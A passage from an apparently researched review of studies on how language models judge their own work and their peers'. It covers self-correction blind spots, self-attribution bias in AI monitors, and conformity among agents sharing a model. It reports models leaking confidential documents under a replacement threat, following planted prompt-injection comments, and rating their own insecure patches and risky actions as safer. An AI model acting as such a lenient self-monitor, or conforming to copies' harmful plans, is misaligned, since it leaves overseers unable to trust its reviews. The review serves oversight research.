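| Trivial questions | 286 | 0.910 | 0.499 | 45% | 0.957 |
| School mathematics | 1,313 | 0.881 | 0.183 | 79% | 0.796 |
| Harder mathematics | 448 | 0.620 | 0.200 | 68% | 0.504 |

For school mathematics, the calculation is 1 − 0.183/0.881 = 0.79. Tsui's overall average blind spot is 64.5%. Models differed widely, especially on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn and Mistral Small from 4%. Two closed models that allow prefills had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even so, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% of those in its own.

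The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error. This cut the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the figures don't measure how often these words would make a model abandon a correct answer. Other researchers have found that self-correction can make models do so.

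The result isn't evidence about authorship, because the mistakes the models overlooked were written by a person, GPT-4.1 or some other model, and Tsui put them in the model's turn. The two versions also differ in the error's position in the conversation, not only in who seems to be speaking. When the error is in the user's message, the model has a whole new reply in which to respond to it. When the error is in its own reply, the model has to interrupt itself at a point where the answer looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position, and limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship".

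Tsui also tested real errors by showing three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, as if someone else had made them. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, but some of the right answers may have come from a second attempt at the question rather than from noticing the mistake.

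### Missing habits of correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for a chat model write polished ones, and people who compare answers prefer those without false starts. As a result, the training data contains few replies that include a mistake and then a correction.

To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in public training sets. In five widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers, the median example had none, and 95% had at most one. In two sets of traces written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Those traces are much longer, which explains some of the difference but probably not all.

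Tsui then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 such traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Its accuracy on school mathematics errors rose from 2% to 36% when the errors were in its own turn, and fell from 65% to 56% when the same errors were in the user's turn. The fall also makes the blind spot look smaller, but the gain was much larger. Over 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking its work.

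Reasoning models did much better than ordinary chat models. Their blind spots were small and sometimes slightly negative, in which case the model recovered from errors in its own turn a little more often than from errors in the user's. The clearest comparison is between the two modes of Qwen3-14B, which use the same weights. Averaged over the three sets, the model reached the right answer after an error in its own turn 12% of the time with reasoning off and 84% of the time with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the 12% to 87%.

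Even after DeepSeek trained it on reasoning traces, an 8-billion-parameter Llama still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. Stronger models may also have more trouble correcting their own errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate, while stronger models' errors are deeper. How well a strong model recovers from a planted arithmetic slip is therefore a poor guide to how well it would catch a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding.

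Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside small Llama and Qwen models. He recorded the network's activity at the last token of each planted error, both when the error was in the model's own turn and when it was in the user's. The average difference between the two gave a direction that reflects whose turn the error is in. He then shifted the activity away from the "own turn" side while the model processed an error in its own reply. On school mathematics, this raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 26%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 2%. Whose turn the error is in therefore explains part of the blind spot, but 26% is still well below the 65% Llama reached when the error was in the user's turn.

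"Wait" worked better but hardly moved the activity along this direction. Tsui infers that correction depends on at least two separate mechanisms, one that responds to whose turn the text is in and another triggered by the correction word.

### A mathematical account and its problems

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. A model's internal state at each token depends on its state at earlier tokens, so if an error disturbs the state slightly, each later step may shrink or enlarge the disturbance. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply the effects of these steps into one matrix, F, and use its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. When F acts repeatedly, a disturbance eventually dies out if ρ is below 1 and can keep growing if ρ is above 1.

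They claim that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. They estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventionally trained models, which had blind spots of 64% and 62%. For two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, the estimates were 0.81 and 0.74, and the blind spots were 10% and 7%. This agrees with Tsui's observation that reasoning models do better.

Petrova and Vejsiu argue that models catch other people's errors because an outside error enters as fixed text, whereas an internal one is a disturbance in the model's state. But in Tsui's experiment, the experimenter supplied both errors as fixed text and changed only the marker around them, so the theory does not describe the effect it is meant to explain.

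Petrova and Vejsiu's formula for correction words has a similar flaw. It predicts that a word works if the size of the change it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For a model with ρ = 1.31 this threshold is −0.13, so every word should work, which doesn't fit Tsui's finding that "Wait" works better than "But". They call the threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, which is exactly where their theory places the blind spot. They check the formula against "Wait" at ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

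Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across its four models before any intervention, but its own figures for those models average 36%. The 64.5% is identical to Tsui's average for a different set of 14 models. The paper adds little to what Tsui's training experiment already suggests.

### Rating one's own actions

A model that doesn't interrupt its own reply to correct a mistake shows a fairly mild fault. It would be more worrying if a model were too lenient when asked to assess its own work. Khullar and colleagues tested for such leniency in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using tasks that resemble the work of coding and computer-use agents.

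One task was the patch rating described earlier. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed, so that wrong patches would be common, and ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked. In another task, they planted code comments that looked like notes from the maintainers and contained instructions to do something insecure. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. They kept only the cases where the model had followed the planted comment, then asked it to rate the security risk of its patch or decide whether the patch should go ahead.

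Two more sets cover computer use. One has 200 situations written in advance, half of them phishing or scam emails. The other comes from an earlier study in which AI assistants, threatened with replacement, process a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The three formats are the ones described earlier: a baseline that puts the action in a user turn of a new conversation, a same-turn format, and a previous-turn format in which a follow-up question asks for the rating.

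The AUROC for the patches is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. In 100 such pairs, the judge would put about one in the wrong order in the baseline (0.99), about 11 in the same-turn format (0.89) and about 8 in the previous-turn format (0.92). The baseline AUROC is very high for a judge that only reads the code, so many of the failing patches were probably easy to spot.

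The consequences were larger when a model had to make a decision. In one of the settings with planted comments, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own. Some ratings reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 in the baseline and 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of this work, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the experimenters had forced them to click it.

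Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the insecure patches, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. In Tsui's tests with planted errors, by contrast, reasoning made a large difference. A model that reasons at length seems to notice an arithmetic slip in its own turn, but may still rate a patch it has just written too highly.

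The paper's results also suggest that developers could overestimate such monitors in testing. The bias is largest when the judge wrote the patch itself, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of patches from other sources will see little bias. The monitor may then do worse when it has to check its own work.

### Who judged whose code

The evidence that authorship matters comes from comparing ratings of a model's own patches with ratings of other models' patches in the same formats. For patches by another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. However, Khullar and colleagues describe this comparison inconsistently. In the main text, they describe Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code and rated it in the own-code condition, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated it in the other condition.

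The caption is more specific and is probably the correct version. If so, different judges graded the same code, and part of the difference might be because GPT-5 is a more lenient judge than Claude Sonnet 4, whoever wrote the code.

Other tests in the paper make this unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers had the models rate their own and one another's patches, and measured how much each rating rose when the format changed from baseline to previous-turn. Ratings rose most when a model rated its own patch. The same pattern appeared in risk ratings of insecure patches and in ratings of short stories about moral dilemmas.

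The pattern has exceptions. Models underestimated the risk of the 200 prepared computer-use situations when these appeared as their own actions, although no model had produced them. But seven of the ten models, on average, rated harmful essays written by other sources more harshly when the conversation attributed the essays to the model. Gemma 3 27B had the largest such shift, at 2.4 points on the ten-point scale. Placing text in a model's turn evidently does not have a uniform effect when the model did not write it.

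The setup is also an imperfect test of how models judge their own work. In the same-turn format, the model rated a patch it had written in response to a prompt that did not ask for a rating, and reasoning models could no longer see the reasoning behind their patches. Khullar and colleagues think this may have made the measured bias smaller than it would be in practice. Their tasks were also short, and they do not know whether or how the bias changes over a long working session.

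### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the conversation itself makes a model lenient, the obvious remedy is to have it review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had written 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as working days. The model then looked for the errors under four conditions, with three runs of each.

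Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real errors with the share of real errors that the review reported. A review would score 100% if it found every error and reported nothing else.

| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The work alone | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The work and the prompt that had asked for it | 23.8% |
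| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

All of these scores are low, and the differences are smaller than the paper's title suggests. In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the new session beat every alternative. He later found that, for one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results. He could not confirm that the model had written them, so he excluded that run. Without it, the new session's advantage is no longer significant over a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or over a new session that could see the request (p = 0.057). It remains significant only over a second review in the same session (p = 0.004).

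In this comparison, Claude wrote its reviews in Korean in the old session and in English in the new one, and both were scored against a list of errors written in Korean. This may have lowered the new session's score, but English may also have helped Claude reason, so it's hard to tell which session the difference in language favored. The errors were also planted, as in Tsui's benchmark, and a model may judge mistakes more fairly when it didn't make them.

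The experiment therefore gives modest support for using a new session for a second review, but it does not establish that a single review is better in a new session than in the old one. Khullar and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for a new context, but they asked the model to rate a whole patch, while Song asked it to find specific errors. A new session may make a model rate its own work less generously without making it much better at finding errors.

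### Commitment, habit or familiarity

Khullar and colleagues suspect that writing something acts as a commitment that biases how the model then judges it. Tsui's explanation is that models lack a habit of correction. A third possibility, the familiarity account, is that judges favour text they find predictable.

The best explanation for why models leave planted errors uncorrected is that they seldom check their work unless asked. This fits the counts of correction words, the improvement after fine-tuning and the difference between the two modes of Qwen3-14B. But it can't explain Khullar and colleagues' results, because their prompt asked the model to assess its work, and more reasoning did not help.

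Familiarity alone does not easily explain the baseline result. A patch contains the same words in a user turn as in an assistant turn, and the same model wrote it in both cases. If models rated predictable text generously wherever it appeared, they would also have been lenient in the new conversation, but they were very accurate there. Familiarity does vary somewhat with position, since G. and Lindsey found that a model's extra confidence on its own text was greatest in the assistant turn. It could therefore contribute to the bias, but testing this would require measuring perplexity and ratings on the same patches, which none of these studies does.

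If a model were committed to whatever appears in the assistant turn, that would explain why the position matters, but not why other models' patches gained so little from it. To explain both, the model would have to respond to the position and also to some sign that the text is its own. G. and Lindsey's prefill experiments suggest a possible sign. On at least some topics, a model can compare a reply with what it had planned to write, and it may deny having written the reply if the two don't match. It would then have no reason to favor a patch it doesn't recognize as its own. This would also explain why saying "you wrote this" in a user turn has little effect, since the label supplies neither the position nor the earlier plan. But this remains a guess, because nobody has yet looked inside a network while it rates its own patch.

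A reader commenting on *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, proposed a simpler cause. The patch may appear in the context twice, once when the model writes it and again when the model rates it, and repetition alone might raise the rating, similar to the illusory truth effect. But repetition alone should also have raised the ratings of other models' patches, and those rose little.

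Models probably fail to correct planted errors and inflate ratings of their own work for different reasons. The models Tsui tested fail to start checking, and more training on corrections largely fixes this. The models Khullar and colleagues tested do check, but they judge more leniently when the work is their own and the conversation presents it as theirs.

### What a second instance inherits

A second instance of a model normally receives the first one's work in a user or tool turn. This resembles the baseline in Khullar and colleagues' experiments and the user-turn condition in Tsui's, and in both, models judged more accurately than when the text was in their own turn. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly avoid the blind spot because an error in one agent's own output reaches the next agent as external input.

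In the earlier example, one coding agent sends another a plan to switch off a security check. These experiments give no reason to think the second agent would be as lenient about the plan as the first. If asked to rate the risk, it would probably rate the plan much as it would rate a stranger's, because the stated author made little difference to how models rated insecure patches. An agent in the middle of a task may not be asked, but Tsui's models corrected errors in a user's message without being asked.

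This doesn't settle whether sharing a model with the author affects a judge's ratings. Khullar and colleagues compared models by how much a rating changed between formats. They did not use this comparison to test whether, in the baseline, a judge rates its own model's patches higher than equally good patches from other models. Another LessWrong reader asked about that baseline difference, which is the one that matters for influence between copies. The research on model judges described earlier gives a partial answer for harmless text, where judges usually preferred their own model's text only slightly and sometimes not at all.

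A copy may also be a poor reviewer for reasons unrelated to trust. Tsui's small models still failed on about 90% or more of their own mistakes when these appeared in a user's message, presumably because they didn't know the answer. Song reports that one session drafted his paper and a new session reviewed it, finding 15 errors, including figures that differed between the abstract and the tables. Neither session noticed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect authors. Another session found those only because it was asked to check the references. Copies of a model may overlook the same things, so a second copy's approval is weaker evidence than it seems, even if that copy judges as strictly as it can.

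In some systems, the second instance continues the first one's conversation. An agent may copy its whole conversation and let the copies continue in parallel, or an orchestrating program may start a new instance from the old one's transcript. The first instance's work then appears in the new instance's assistant turns, and the two share weights and most of their context. The new instance can't distinguish this work from its own earlier turns, so it should inherit the leniency in full. Developers have a reason to build systems this way, since a follow-up question in an existing conversation can reuse earlier computation. Khullar and colleagues mention this saving as one reason the follow-up format is tempting, and recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a judgement.

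An agent can also restate a message it received, which puts the content in its own turn and its own words. Suppose the second coding agent reads the plan in a user turn and begins its reply by rewriting it, for example as a list of steps. If someone then asks whether the steps are safe, the situation resembles the previous-turn format, where models underrated the risk of their own actions. The agent might have been properly critical of the message and still be too lenient with its own version. Checking each message before the agent writes about it would avoid this, and so would having a separate instance check it while seeing only the message.

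## Whether agents follow peers that run on the same model

An agent in a larger system often receives messages from several other agents at once. Suppose six copies of the second coding agent's own model tell it that the security check can be removed. If it agrees, it may be treating their agreement as evidence or favouring agents of its own kind, or it might have reached the same conclusion without them. Conformity means giving up one's own answer for the one a group of peers endorses. Psychologists measured it in people long before anyone tested language models.

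### Conformity in people

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine actors. Each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a line on a card. On certain trials the actors, who answered first, all gave the same obviously wrong answer. Participants gave the same answer about 32% of the time, as Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani recount in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). When one actor answered correctly, the figure dropped to about 5.5%.

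Abrams and colleagues (1990) added group membership to this design. According to Soffer and colleagues, people adopted the wrong answer 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group, 8% when it belonged to another group, and 32% in a neutral condition.

People may follow a group because its agreement is evidence, especially when they are unsure, or because they don't want to stand out. Only the first reason seems to apply to a language model, which has no reputation to protect. Models may still have learned to trust insiders and doubt outsiders from human writing, where people often do this. Soffer and colleagues think this learned habit is the most likely source of the group effects they found.

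### BenchForm

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions for measuring conformity in language models. The tested model answers each question alone, and then again after six other agents have given answers that the researchers fixed in advance. All six are right in one setup and wrong in another. Two more setups add a history of earlier questions. In the Trust setup, the six answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. The Doubt setup reverses this pattern.

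For the setups meant to mislead, the conformity rate is the share of correct answers that the model loses:

conformity rate = (right alone, wrong after seeing the peers) / (right alone)

Weng and colleagues tested 11 models and compared the largest from each of five series. When the peers were simply wrong, these five lost 23.5% of their correct answers on average, from 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B. When the peers had been right before, the average rose to 31.3%. It was 47.2% in the Doubt setup, but "conformity" is an odd name for that result, because the peers' final answer was correct and the model erred by not following it. Smaller models could be much easier to sway. Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its correct answers when the group was wrong, compared with 28.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

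These models evidently take a peer's track record into account. Llama 3 70B lost 33.9% of its correct answers after one round in which the peers had been right, and 44.4% after five such rounds. But BenchForm's peers have no identity beyond their answers, so it can't show whether a model gives more weight to peers that run on the same model.

### Peers with a group label

Soffer and colleagues tested this with 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included a version of Asch's line test drawn in text characters, science questions at school and university level, and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a new context, with the answers of seven peers who had all chosen the same wrong option. The conformity rate here is stricter than BenchForm's, since it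 counts only cases where the model switched to the majority's answer:

conformity rate = (switched to the majority's wrong answer) / (questions it had answered correctly alone)

Without any group labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to the system prompt assigning the model to a group, and labeled each peer's answer with a group. They used three kinds of group. The first was a meaningless division into Group Blue and Group Green. The second separated AI assistants from human participants. The third grouped models by family. For example, a Qwen model was told that it was a Qwen language model, and that some participants were also Qwen models while others were GPT models.

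The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer when they had to answer immediately and when the prompt asked them to reason first. Without labels, the rates were 13.3% and 6.7%, respectively.

| Groups | Majority from own group | Majority from other group | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
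| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

When models answered immediately, a majority from their own group influenced them slightly more than an unlabelled majority did. The average increase was 3.5 points, compared with 26 points in Abrams and colleagues' experiment. Majorities from other groups usually had much less influence than unlabelled ones, but models followed human majorities about as often as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to defer to people, or that models already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human.

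The rise from 13.3% to 16.4% for model families was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less with any label. Excluding this model, the rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.0017), but this evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests because the outlier was removed after the fact. The evidence is much stronger that models follow a wrong majority from their own family more often than one labelled GPT. The gap was 9.5 points and highly significant.

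Telling Qwen models that their peers were also from the Qwen family raised conformity by almost exactly as much as giving the peers a meaningless colour label. Part of the drop in conformity when the peers were labelled as GPT models may be a reaction to the name GPT. Swapping the colours made no difference, but the researchers could not swap the families because none of the 12 models was a GPT model.

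### What scripted peers can show

The researchers wrote the peers' answers in advance instead of generating them with Qwen or GPT models. Each peer contributed only a label and a single letter, such as "C". The experiment therefore tests responses to labeled text in a user turn, and isn't evidence about text that the same model wrote.

A single letter has no style, so the model could not have recognised its own writing in it or found a Qwen peer's answer easier to read than a GPT peer's. Soffer and colleagues defend the design on the grounds that a live peer's answer and a scripted one look the same to the model reading them. That is true for a single letter, but a real copy would usually explain its answer, and the model might find the explanation unusually predictable. The label also named only a model family, and Qwen models can be quite different from one another, so it did not identify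 the peers as exact copies.

Seven real copies of the model would seldom agree on a wrong answer to the experiment's questions. The experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, with the most likely token chosen at each step, so a copy given the same question and prompt would have given the same correct answer. Seven copies could agree on a wrong answer only if something in their contexts misled all of them, such as a document planted by an attacker.

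### A peer who gives the right answer

In Asch's experiment, participants rarely conformed to the majority when one actor dissented. Soffer and colleagues repeated this by having the fourth of the seven peers give the correct answer. Without group labels, average conformity rose only slightly, from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less, while five of the smaller models conformed more.

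With labels, the effect depended on the dissenter's group. The figures are averages over the three kinds of group, for models that answered immediately.

| Wrong majority | No dissenter | Dissenter from the model's own group | Dissenter from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to adopt the majority's wrong answer. Conformity rose from 16.4% to 21.6% when the groups were model families, and from 17.4% to 20.0% when a lone human contradicted a group of AI assistants. Perhaps the outsider makes the division between the groups more noticeable, which makes the model more likely to side with its own.

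This could matter for the common safeguard of adding a reviewer model from a different company to a team of agents that all run on the same model. If the messages carry the models' names, the reviewer's objection might push another agent further towards its own team's mistake. However, these were one-letter answers without reasons, and a reviewer that pointed to the faulty line of code would probably do better.

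### Reasoning and credentials

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. On average, neither kind of majority then produced a significantly different rate of conformity from an unlabelled one. Dissent from an outsider also largely stopped backfiring. For model families, a dissenter from the other family raised conformity only from 8.1% to 8.4%.

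Soffer and colleagues say that reasoning neutralises the group effects, which is a little too strong. Models that reasoned still followed a wrong majority from their own family 8.1% of the time and one labelled GPT 4.7% of the time. Comparing these two majorities directly, rather than each with the unlabelled one, gives a gap of 3.3 points, which is significant (p = 0.0017) but only about a third of the original gap.

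Reasoning also has drawbacks. Developers pay for the extra tokens and may switch it off for routine messages. Soffer and colleagues cite Qu and colleagues, who found that reasoning makes models less willing to follow a majority even when the majority is correct.

The researchers also replaced the groups with safety credentials, describing peers as safety-aligned or unaligned, or as audited or unaudited. These had a larger effect than the family names. When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, it followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time if the peers had the credential and 6.2% if they didn't. The credential also counted for more than group loyalty in this test, since a model told that it lacked the credential still followed peers who had it (18.9%) more often than peers who also lacked it (11.8%).

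A label such as "another copy of you" might influence a model partly by implying that the peer is reliable, because a model that considers itself careful and honest may expect the same of its copies. Soffer and colleagues recommend that systems verify such claims outside the model, through authenticated communication between agents.

### Similar personas

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, studied a different kind of similarity, that between personas. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B one-sentence personas and showed them answers from peers whose personas ranged from almost the same to completely unrelated. For example, a model playing a software engineer might see one answer from a data scientist and another from an artist.

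In the simplest test, a model saw one wrong answer from one peer. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often when the peer's persona was similar to their own, on all six question sets reported, and the gap ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. On the difficult knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% of the time from a dissimilar one.

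The team also showed models two peers who gave different wrong answers, and measured favouritism as a difference between two probabilities:

favouritism = P(adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's bias toward the more similar peer rose from 4.3 points when the two peers were about equally similar to it to 20.8 points when they differed most in similarity. This bias could lead it to wrong answers. When the peers were at opposite ends of the similarity scale, GPT-4o was right 87.0% of the time if the similar peer gave the correct answer, but only 58.0% if the dissimilar peer did.

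When the researchers hid the peers' personas, the favouritism fell close to zero. An instruction to judge each answer by its factual correctness, whoever gave it, also reduced the favouritism considerably. Favouritism was stronger on subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across the 57 MMLU subjects). Similarly, Soffer and colleagues found that conformity was highest on the tasks that were hardest for the models.

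A persona also suggests what an agent knows, which makes these results harder to interpret. An agent playing an engineer may prefer a data scientist's answer to a technical question over an artist's simply because the data scientist is more likely to know the answer. Lei and colleagues used many starting personas, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it, since an artist persona can also be a reasonable sign of knowledge about art.

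These peers' answers were scripted too, so the experiment again varied how the peers were described, not which model wrote their answers. Its most direct implication for copies of one model is that giving them different roles can make them trust each other less. If a developer tells one instance that it is a cautious security auditor and another that it is an ambitious release manager, each may discount the other's opinion even though they have the same weights.

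Soffer and colleagues mention other studies, including two by Lee (2026), in which arbitrary group labels affected how models divided resources and whom they trusted. One is titled *Language model agents show in-group trust bias invisible to standard behavioural audits*.

### Playing against oneself

The label closest to "another copy of you" comes from an economics experiment. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four language models repeatedly play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot that then grows and is shared equally. Everybody gains if all players contribute, but each one does better by holding back. Telling a model that it was playing with itself rather than with other AI agents changed how much it cooperated.

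A model might cooperate more with players it thinks are copies of itself without being more likely to believe what they say. It can expect copies to choose much as it does, which is a reason to change its strategy even if it considers them no more honest or better informed than other players.

Labels alone can therefore change how a model treats its peers, and some of the effects are large enough to matter in a system that passes identities along with messages. Agents may also invent such labels for themselves, and those involved in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face called themselves "the swarm". But a shared family name has had no more influence than a shared colour, and labels have less effect when models reason. The effect of labels on wrong answers also tells us little about their effect on harmful plans, because a label can make a model more willing to accept a colleague's answer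 to a logic puzzle without making it more willing to delete a log entry.

### Peers that really run on the same model

To test whether shared weights matter, researchers have to run the peers as well as label them. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had groups of seven agents, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, judge whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false.

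In one arrangement, a central agent, or hub, collected the other agents' reports and made the decision. Each report contained a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a justification of under 100 words. The hub received these in its prompt without the names of the models that wrote them, so this is evidence about messages from other instances rather than about labels. A formula then combined the hub's verdict with the others:

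s = [αpy + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αp + (1 − α)Σpⱼ]

Here y is the hub's verdict (0 for true, 1 for false) and p is its confidence, while yⱼ and pⱼ are the verdict and confidence of each other agent j. The final decision is "false" if s is at least 0.5. α sets how much the hub relies on itself and was 0.75 in the experiment with mixed models.

In that experiment, one branch of the group ran on the same model as the hub, and the other ran on a different model. The table shows how often the hub's decision matched each branch's verdicts and how accurate each branch was.

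| Hub | Model in the other branch | Agreement with own-model branch | Agreement with other branch | Accuracy of own-model branch | Accuracy of other branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 74% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 81% | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 8B | 86% | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 72% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
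| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 84% | 77% | 72% | 76% |

In all six cases, the hub agreed more with the branch that shared its model, by 7 to 13 points. In three of them, that branch was the less accurate one. Han and colleagues suggest that a hub is more receptive to arguments that resemble its own reasoning. If so, the same effect could make a harmful message from a copy more persuasive.

### Agreement without influence

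But the hub would probably agree more with agents running its own model even if it ignored the reports. The hub and the agents in its own branch read the same claims with the same weights, so they tend to judge doubtful ones the same way and make the same mistakes. The other agents gave their verdicts before the hub did, so they can't have been following it.

A short calculation shows how much room this leaves. If two agents are right with probabilities a and b, the chance that they agree on a true-or-false question is

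P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + 2c

where c is the covariance, which is positive if they tend to be right and wrong on the same claims. The GPT-3.5 hub's decisions were 77% accurate. Its own branch was 73% accurate, and the GPT-4o branch 77%. If their mistakes were unrelated, c would be zero, and the hub would agree with its own branch 62% of the time and with the GPT-4o branch 65% of the time. It actually agreed 81% and 69% of the time, so c was about 0.09 for its own branch and 0.02 for the other.

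The larger covariance could mean that the hub adopted its own branch's conclusions, including the wrong ones, or equally that GPT-3.5 agents make the same mistakes separately. Comparing GPT-4o and Llama as each other's rivals does not settle this. Each hub agreed more with its own model, which rules out one model writing better reports as the cause, but both explanations predict this result.

Han and colleagues used real peers but did not record the hub's verdict before it read any reports. If the hub already agreed with its own branch just as often at that point, influence would not be needed to explain the agreement. BenchForm and the experiments of Soffer and colleagues record the model's answer alone, but their peers are scripted.

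Some of the paper's other figures don't fit its description. When α is 0, the formula ignores the hub and takes the confidence-weighted majority of the other agents, so the hub should match as many of them as possible. But in the simplest arrangement, where all agents ran on one model, agreement was 62–65% at α = 0 and 79–87% at α = 0.75. The outlying agents' accuracy also varied with α, although they answered before the formula applied. For GPT-4o, it was 65% at α = 0 and 77% at α = 0.75. The pattern in the table may still be right, since we would expect it from agents with shared weights, but the exact numbers may be unreliable, and the models are old.

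### How quickly groups converge

Han and colleagues also tested groups without a hub, in which all seven agents exchanged reports over several rounds until they agreed. They used 50 of the claims and varied the mix from seven GPT-3.5 agents to seven GPT-4o agents. Groups running on one model agreed faster than mixed groups. Accuracy depended instead on which model was in the majority, and was higher when it was GPT-4o.

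Agents with the same weights could also agree faster without trusting each other more, because they tend to start closer together. If six of seven agents start with the same verdict, only one has to change its verdict, whereas a group split four to three has more disagreement to resolve. The formula also pulls every agent towards the group's average in each round, regardless of which agents are in the group.

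Fast agreement can still be harmful, because agents then challenge a shared mistake less. In one of the paper's examples, seven agents considered the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly rejected it at first. The other three argued that a spider might head for the nearest cover, which could be a person. After three rounds all seven accepted the claim, with confidences between 0.71 and 0.80, although no agent's confidence had been above 0.63 at the start.

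When agents really do share weights, then, the evidence shows more agreement between them but not more influence. Because of that agreement, a consensus among copies is still weak evidence, as is one copy's review of another's work. Soffer and colleagues point out that an agent that adopts the majority's answer also adds a vote without adding evidence, and they recommend that each agent commit to an answer before it sees any others. In the coding example, the second agent would record its view of the security check before opening its messages. A developer could then see whether the six copies had changed its mind or whether it had been willing to switch off the check from the start.

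## Measuring whether same-model authorship makes an argument more persuasive

The hubs in Han and colleagues' experiment agreed more often with agents that ran on their own model, but the researchers did not record the hubs' opinions before the hubs read the reports. Measuring persuasion requires the reader's opinion before and after the message. Separating the same-model effect from the author's skill and the reader's susceptibility also requires at least two models that each write arguments and read all of them.

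Most of the studies below present the argument in a user turn without naming its author, so their evidence is about messages from another instance.

### Two authors and two readers

Let s(i, j) be the average shift in reader i's belief after an argument by author j, measured in the direction the author argued for. A simple model adds up separate contributions:

s(i, j) = μ + rᵢ + aⱼ + mᵢ·[i = j]

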